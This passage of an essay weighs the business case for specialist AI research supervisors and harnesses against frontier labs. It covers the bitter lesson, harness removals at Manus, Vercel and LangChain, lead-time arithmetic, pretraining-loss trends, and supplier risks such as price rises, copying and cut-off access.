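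It's a reasonable explanation, but the study didn't compare the same model with and without that kind of training. If it is right, part of the problem has an easy fix, which a lab can build as easily as a specialist can. Like Co-Scientist's tournament, a harness can have the model pick the better of two ideas instead of judging whether one idea is good.

People in the mass market also use models for more than chat now. Labs sell agents that work for hours on large programs, and a customer paying for a working program has little use for flattery. A lab can also make a separate model for scientists, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind.

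Specialists also have customers to please. A drug company that has spent two years on a target may not want to hear that the target is hopeless, and a specialist that charges per discovery has a reason to present weak results as discoveries. Selling to experts probably helps, because they are better at catching bad results, but it doesn't remove the temptation to tell customers what they want to hear.

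### What never gets into a paper

Published papers leave out much of what a scientist knows. Reinhardt's *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* gives the example of growing carbon nanotubes. A paper may say to heat the carbon source to 800°C in a reactor with a nickel catalyst. It won't say that the reactor needs three hours to reach an even temperature, that residue from the last run affects the yield, or that the supplier's carbon varies from batch to batch. When a run fails, someone has to work out which of these was the cause. A model trained only on papers has very few examples of that work to learn from.

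Frontier labs trained their models on the internet, which mostly lacks this knowledge. A company with its own laboratory could record it. Lila Sciences is building laboratories to test the hypotheses its AI produces. It raised $235 million at a valuation of about $1.23 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025).

However, Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a mathematical or programming idea costs almost nothing to check, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If each of Faraday's 53,000 training attempts had needed a week-long laboratory test, with 100 running at once, the training would have taken just over ten years. At $1,000 a test, it would have cost $53 million. So a specialist with a laboratory can't simply copy the methods that worked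 for code, because it needs to learn from far fewer results. Zitnik also still leaves the choice of experiments to scientists.

Reinhardt doubts that start-ups will collect this knowledge, except in very profitable niches such as health. Investors push them to build products, and a company that recorded everything would have good reason not to share it. Reinhardt therefore proposes that the US government spend $2 billion over eight years on laboratories that do research and record how they do it. If these laboratories were funded and qualified users could access the data, AI labs and specialists could both train on it.

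Labs can also buy what they lack. They already pay companies such as Mercor to find experts, and they could buy laboratory records or build their own laboratories. But in the management test, a small model trained on past decisions scored about 18 points higher than the experts' majority vote, so records may be worth more than experts. If so, the advantage belongs to whoever has records that nobody else can get.

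Specialists can also express taste in the instructions they write for an agent. Jason Steiner, who writes a newsletter on AI and biology, argued in May 2025 that such instructions would distinguish scientific agents from one another. For example, an agent may spend far too long trying to repair a failed tool when it should move on, and someone with experience can write a rule for that. Steiner thought this kind of judgement would be hard to train, because the reward has to come either from slow experiments or from a judge that already has taste. Rubrics and publication records have since provided judges that are at least partly useful. Steiner also observed that coding assistants can reproduce most agents' logic quite easily, which weakens the position of a company whose main asset is its prompts.

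### Edison and FutureHouse

FutureHouse, the non-profit behind the drug-finding system Robin, offers a test of whether anyone will pay for such systems. In November 2025 its leaders started a company, Edison Scientific, to sell the technology. Rodriques and White (2025) write in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that users kept asking for higher limits and that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had been in touch. They didn't think a charity should spend philanthropic money on the payment systems and sales needed to meet this demand.

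They also make the boldest claim for specialised training, that reinforcement learning on tasks such as literature search, protein engineering and chemical reasoning produced agents that beat frontier models "by up to 50 points". That was the best case, and they don't say in the announcement which test or rival model produced it. The rival models also dated from 2025 or earlier. Robin's drug discovery is a published result and deserves more weight, but a drug working in a dish doesn't show that specialised training made the difference.

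Edison has since found investors and partners. It raised $70 million in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Edison Scientific raises $70M to build autonomous AI scientists for research* (2025). Metz of Bloomberg put its valuation at $250 million. Its main product is Kosmos, an AI system for generating and investigating hypotheses.

*Building AI-Native Biopharma* (Rodriques, May 2026) announced a partnership between Edison and the drug company Incyte. Edison wants its systems to keep learning from a company's own research results. Contract Pharma reports that the systems will be trained on Incyte's experimental and clinical data, so that the data becomes a "compounding asset".

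In June Edison Scientific (2026) announced a second partnership, with Population Health Partners, a firm that creates biotechnology companies. The firm's earlier companies include Metsera, an obesity drug maker that Pfizer bought for up to $10 billion. Edison Scientific says it will use Kosmos throughout the process of creating new companies.

The Incyte deal is the better evidence for the specialists' case, because it gives Edison's systems access to records that a general-purpose model has probably never been trained on. But the records come from Incyte, so if they turn out to be the valuable part, Incyte can take them to another supplier, including a frontier lab that offers to train a private copy of its model. Edison's best protection would be what it learns about running such projects and can reuse for other customers, though a drug company may not want its rivals to benefit from that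 knowledge.

A valuation shows what investors expect, and a partnership shows that a customer is willing to try a product, but neither shows how much the customer pays or whether it would pay as much after comparing the product with the newest general-purpose model. One small case is Visium, which makes AI agents for drug companies. Wheatley (2026), in *After 8 years bootstrapped, Visium bags $9M to scale its sovereign biopharma AI agents*, reports that it went eight years without outside investors. A company can seldom do that without paying customers, though for much of that time they can't have been paying for agents of the present kind.

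### If the labs keep their best models

A lab might train excellent research judgement into a model and then not sell it. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Neither company had adopted that as policy. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

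Specialists would benefit if labs withheld their best models, because customers can compare only the products they can buy. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects a year, and each success is worth $50,000. The best public model succeeds at 20 of them, the same model under a specialist's supervisor succeeds at 30, and a lab's internal model would succeed at 60. While the lab keeps that model to itself, the supervisor adds ten successes and is worth up to $500,000 a year. If the lab starts selling the model at a similar price, the supervisor is worth buying only if it raises the number of successes above 60.

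A lab can also release a model and hold back only its research ability, as Anthropic did when it limited what Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research. An outside supervisor might supply the missing ability, but the limits may also stop the model from carrying out the supervisor's instructions. Specialists can avoid this by building on open-weight models, which are weaker, but no supplier can take them back.

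The market would still be less secure than the example suggests. A lab could use its internal model to make discoveries and sell those instead. It could also have the model write a harness for a weaker public model, as GPT-5.5 did for a smaller model in the experiment by Qian and colleagues. This might give customers some of the withheld ability.

Every lab would also have to hold back. If four labs each had an 80% chance of holding back and decided independently, there would be only a 41% chance that all four did (0.8⁴). The true figure could be higher, because the labs share many worries, or lower, because the only lab to sell such a model could charge a great deal for it.

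Specialists' prospects also depend on why the labs are withholding a model. If the model is dangerous because it is hard to control, a specialist using a weaker model may be able to offer good research judgement without the same danger. If the danger is the research ability itself, for instance because it would help someone design a weapon, a specialist's system becomes just as dangerous once it is good enough. The specialist would then have a market only while its product stayed well short of the ability the labs were withholding.

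## Whether better general models make supervisors unnecessary

If the labs do sell their best models, a specialist's system has to stay useful while the model inside it keeps improving. Some engineers who build such systems doubt that it can. They expect absorption, in which a new general-purpose model does without help what a supervisory system did for its predecessor.

### The bitter lesson

The usual argument that better general models will make supervisors unnecessary comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on the history of AI. Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method with far more computation overtakes it.

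The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give their programs an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, massive search also succeeded in Go, helped by learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can't use more of it falls behind.

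A harness rule that requires five rival explanations before any experiment is human knowledge of this kind. It may help a weak model, but a stronger one might detect immediately that someone had mislabelled the satellite pictures, and the rule would then delay it by hours. As models improve, the rule eventually does more harm than good and somebody deletes it.

Sutton gives no timetable for this, and the gap between chess and Go shows how much the timing can vary. He also accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. A short-term gain is of little use to a researcher who wants a lasting method, but a company can profit from it.

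### What builders have deleted

Several teams have described dismantling their harnesses. Martin, an engineer at LangChain, which makes software for building agents, released a web research system in late 2024 (Martin, 2025). Models were unreliable at using tools at the time, so the system didn't let them use any. It used one model call to split the request into report sections, which workers then researched and wrote in parallel.

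Tool use improved within months, but the workflow couldn't take advantage of it. The workflow also split every request into sections, whether or not that suited the question. Martin replaced it with agents that planned their own research, but each still wrote its own section, and the reports were still disjointed. Martin got a system that ranked in the top ten on a benchmark for this kind of work only after moving all the writing to a single final step.

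This is the published case closest to research judgement, because the model now decides how to divide up a question, which a programmer used to do. But Martin didn't run the old workflow with the new models, so we can't tell from the account how much each change contributed. The new version is still a harness, with separate stages for defining the task, researching it and writing it up.

Manus, a company that sells a general-purpose agent, has rebuilt its system even more often. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, its chief scientist, Ji (2025), counted four rebuilds by July 2025 and attributed them to finding better ways to organise what the model reads, not to new models. There had been five by that October, when Ji said in a talk recorded in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus* that the biggest improvements had all come from removing things and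 trusting the model more.

However, Manus also added a supervisor. Its agent used to keep a to-do list, and in some early tasks it spent about a third of its actions updating the list. Manus replaced the list with a separate planning agent, partly because a second agent can review the work from a different perspective. TinyFish's *Lessons from Building a Deep Research System* describes the opposite change. TinyFish's planner saw only a summary of the conversation, so when a user asked to focus on pricing risks in Southeast Asia, it often widened the research back to the whole market. The company moved planning to the agent that had followed the conversation from the start. Manus was saving tokens and TinyFish was losing information in a handover. A better model would not automatically fix either problem, so neither case is really about a model becoming good enough to work without a planner.

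People often cite *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools*, by the web hosting company Vercel, as an example of absorption. Vercel had an agent that answered employees' questions by querying the company's business data. The old version had 17 tools, including some for planning the analysis and checking the query. The new version has two, which run ordinary computer commands and database queries. On five test questions, successes rose from four to five, and the average time fell from 275 seconds to 77.

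Five questions are too few to show that the agent became more accurate. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would get all five right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The time savings are more convincing. Both versions of the code specify the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so a model upgrade doesn't explain the difference. This suggests that Vercel's harness was limiting a model the company already had. Vercel says the change worked only because its data was well documented.

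The labs have trimmed their own harnesses too. Raykar (2025) reports that the standing instructions in OpenAI's Codex shrank from about 300 lines to 100 when GPT-5 Codex arrived, and that Claude Code's instructions also got shorter and lost an editing tool. Because labs train models inside their harnesses, the models may have learned some of what the instructions used to contain.

Builders do throw away harness code, sometimes within months. Most of what they threw away was instructions for tasks the model could already do. None of these teams reports removing a component that assessed whether a hypothesis was worth another week of work and finding that the new model did this just as well.

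### What a better model can't absorb

Much of what surrounds a model provides things that better weights can't. A model can't read Incyte's unpublished trial results without permission, test a drug on cells without a laboratory, or remember last month's failed experiments unless something stored them. Martin still uses LangChain's software to save the state of unfinished work, and Ji thinks a model will need memory, an environment to act in, and feedback however capable it becomes.

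These parts of a system will last, but a specialist profits from them only while others can't easily get them. A customer such as Incyte may control access to them.

The bitter lesson is also compatible with some systems outside the inner model. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with computation. AlphaEvolve's loop is a search, and with more computation it can try more programs. Faraday learned its judgement from 53,000 attempts, and its developers could train it on more tasks or start from a larger model. Sutton wants developers to build in the means of discovery rather than what people have already discovered, and training a supervisor instead of writing rules roughly does this. The essay does not settle whether the learned judgement should be in the weights of the model that writes the code or a separate model.

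But a larger general-purpose model can still outperform a trained supervisor. At an earlier start-up, Ji trained language models to extract information and search by meaning. Although these models were learned rather than hand-written, they became irrelevant overnight when general-purpose models such as GPT-3 appeared. A trained supervisor avoids the criticism of hand-built knowledge, but its developers must then compete on computation, where the labs have a huge advantage.

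Ji also warns that a company training a model for its product has to fix the actions the model can take and the behaviour that earns a reward, and the product may then change. For Manus, the big change was MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, which turned a short list of possible actions into an open-ended one. Faraday is less exposed to this than most trained agents would be, because its main action is to send a written request to a coding agent, which handles the tools.

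### Substitutes and complements

Whether a better inner model hurts a supervisor depends on what it is better at. Let P(M) be how well a model does alone and P(S, M) how well it does under a supervisor:

Value added by the supervisor = P(S, M) − P(M)

The supervisor and the model improvement are substitutes if this value falls when a better model replaces the old one, and complements if it rises.

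Suppose a research project succeeds only if the system chooses the right experiment and carries it out properly. The chance of success is then the chance of choosing correctly times the chance of executing properly. Suppose also that a supervisor makes all the choices and gets them right 60% of the time, whichever model it directs.

| Inner model | Judgement | Execution | Success alone | Success with supervisor | Supervisor adds |
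|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 50% | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| Executes better | 30% | 90% | 27% | 54% | 27 points |
| Judges better | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Somewhat better judgement, much better execution | 50% | 90% | 45% | 54% | 9 points |
| Judges better than the supervisor | 70% | 90% | 63% | 54% | −9 points |

If a model improves only at execution, the supervisor becomes nearly twice as valuable, because bad code no longer wastes its good choices. If the model's judgement matches the supervisor's, the supervisor adds nothing. In the last row, the model has better judgement, so the supervisor does harm by overruling it, much as some harnesses lowered Gemini's scores in the experiments by Qian and colleagues.

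Real models have improved at both, but unevenly. They now design experiments very well, at least on paper, but most still choose research questions badly. So a supervisor like Faraday, which mainly designs experiments and catches mistakes, is probably closer to a substitute for the next model than a supervisor that could choose good questions would be. Faraday did better with a stronger inner model, but that alone doesn't show which row of the table it belongs in.

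Ji checks whether a design will last by keeping Manus's harness fixed and swapping a weaker model for a stronger one. Manus prefers designs that gain a lot from the swap, on the theory that next year's weak model will be as good as today's strong one. This check is sensible for a company that will always sell the harness and model together, but a company selling a supervisor also needs to run the new model alone to see how much the supervisor adds. In the table, the supervised system rises from 30% to 54% whether the new model only executes better or improves at both, so the check gives the same good result. But the supervisor's own contribution rises to 27 points in the first case and falls to nine in the second.

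### How long a lead has to last

A supervisor that will eventually become unnecessary can still be a good business if it pays for itself first. Lead time is how long a specialist's system stays better than the newest general-purpose model used alone. Suppose training a supervisor costs $3 million and the product then earns a margin of $500,000 a month after paying for the inner model:

Profit = (monthly margin × months of lead) − training cost

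Break-even lead = $3 million ÷ $500,000 = 6 months

With four months of lead, the specialist earns $2 million and loses $1 million overall. With ten, it makes $2 million.

That calculation is optimistic because it assumes customers arrive on the first day. If the margin starts at $100,000 and grows by $100,000 a month until it reaches $500,000, breaking even takes eight months. Training also shortens the time the specialist has to sell the system. If a lab will match the system nine months after work on it begins, and training takes three of those months, the specialist has only six months to sell it.

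Reusing a supervisor makes its cost much easier to recover. If the same supervisor can direct the next inner model without further training, the specialist may spread its $3 million over two or three model generations. If the supervisor needs a $1 million update for each new model, the specialist needs only two months of lead in each later generation to recover that cost. A hand-written harness that costs $300,000 to build would pay for itself in 18 days at full margin. A harness may therefore be the better investment when leads are short, even though the bitter lesson counts against it more than against a trained supervisor.

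New models broke the record on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities eight times from Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in early March 2026, or about once every six weeks. A six-month lead would have had to last through about four of these releases.

The best score rose from 144.6 to 158.6 over the whole period, mostly in small steps, and no single release added more than three points. At that rate, a specialist that never changed its inner model would need a supervisor that added about seven and a half points on the index to stay ahead for six months. A supervisor that added three points would keep it ahead for about ten weeks. These figures are only a rough guide, because research judgement may well improve more slowly or more quickly than the index, and a specialist can put each new model inside its own system.

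### What falling loss says about leads

Pretraining progress at OpenAI has recently sped up a lot, which might shorten leads further. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any post-training. Pachocki argues that today's many AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. If he is right, a better pretrained model should improve almost everything built on it.

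*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a trend to these figures, which come from 13 models predicting the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity used to fall by 2% a year and now falls by 14%. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

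It would be wrong to infer that lead times shrink in proportion, mainly because loss leaves out post-training. If they did, six months would become 26 days, and hardly any supervisor would be worth training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, makes a similar comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining. A specialist who had watched only the loss over those years would have expected a long lead and lost it to reasoning models.

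Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity also gain capability over time, 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier does (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the labs' private models, but if it did, stopping pretraining progress altogether would only about double a specialist's lead.

So far the general capability indexes show no jump to match the one in loss. METR researchers have suggested a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and getting better at this can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have gained more from improvements in loss in some years and more from better use of extra output in others. METR reviewed the researchers' note less thoroughly than its reports.

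The jump may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it previously couldn't exploit. On this account, leads would shrink for a while and then recover. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits a catch-up at OpenAI, though the two companies used different data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

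There are also doubts about the measurement. The held-out sample is small, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, which can shift the scores. A model can also get better at predicting OpenAI's code without getting better at choosing a research question. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A specialist can use it as an early warning that a much stronger inner model is coming, but can't tell from it whether that model will be a substitute or a complement.

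### When the supplier is also a competitor

Even a long lead isn't secure if the specialist's supplier can take the profit. Suppose a specialist completes 1,000 research projects a month and charges $1,000 for each. For each project, it pays a lab $300 for the inner model and has $200 in other costs. That leaves a profit of $500 per project, or $500,000 a month, as in the earlier example.

If the lab raises the model's price to $500 per project, the specialist's margin falls to $300,000 a month, and it needs ten months instead of six to recover its $3 million. Competition between labs limits such increases. If a rival's model does the job equally well for $350, the specialist can switch and still keep $450 per project. Ji counts being able to use different labs' models for different steps as an advantage that companies like Manus have over the labs.

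Switching to an open-weight model isn't always cheaper, because a specialist can depend on a lab's infrastructure as much as on its model. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and in July 2025 the average Manus task had about 100 tokens of input for each token of output. Labs can store text that a model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. For Claude Sonnet, stored input cost $0.30 per million tokens and new input cost $3. Ji found it hard to match this with open-source software, so the labs' best models could be cheaper for Manus than open ones.

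The lab can also copy the specialist's product. Running the model may cost the lab only $100 per project, so it earns $200 of the $300 the specialist pays. If the lab builds an equally good supervisor with the same $200 of other costs, it can sell the service directly for $500 and still earn $200 per project. At that price the specialist earns nothing, because the model and its other costs add up to $500. The lab can therefore drive its customer out of business without giving up any profit per project, although it still has to build the supervisor, and other specialists may move to rival labs for fear of the same treatment.

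Copying is easier when the idea is public. Falck and colleagues published Faraday's method in detail, so a lab could try it without seeing Inherent's data. Labs also pick up features that builders wrote for themselves. Martin noted in the webinar that the developer tools for Claude 4.5 had begun clearing out old tool results automatically, as many builders' own harnesses already did. For a specialist, losing a function to the lab's software is as bad as losing it to the model's weights.

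GPT-Rosalind put OpenAI in direct competition with companies that sell AI systems to drug developers, much as Claude Code competes with other coding tools that run on Anthropic's models. The plugin released with GPT-Rosalind may matter more to the drug-development AI companies than the model itself, because it connects to scientific databases and they had been selling the same kind of connection.

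Finally, the lab can restrict access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes programming tools. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Limits on what a model will do, like those on Fable 5, can have a similar effect.

Contracts make this dependence worse. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms forbade customers to use its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products, with narrow exceptions. Anthropic's commercial terms forbade customers to use its service to build a competing product or train a competing model without its approval. Labs sell research agents themselves, so they could argue that many specialists compete with them, and a specialist's position may depend on whether a lab chooses to enforce these terms.

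Terms like OpenAI's restrict trained supervisors more than harnesses, because a harness written by a programmer isn't a model. Faraday is a model, and its training used OpenAI's models both to write the code and to judge the results. Trained supervisors are best placed to keep improving with more computation, but they may also be the most exposed to their suppliers' contracts.

A specialist could avoid most of these problems, at some loss of quality, by using open-weight models for the coding and the judging. In the earlier example, if an open-weight inner model executes properly 70% of the time, the supervised system succeeds on 42% of projects (0.6 × 0.7), well above the 27% for a frontier model that executes well but judges badly. Once the frontier model's judgement improves to 50%, it succeeds on 45% alone and overtakes the specialist using open-weight models, while a specialist still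 buying the frontier model would succeed on 54%.
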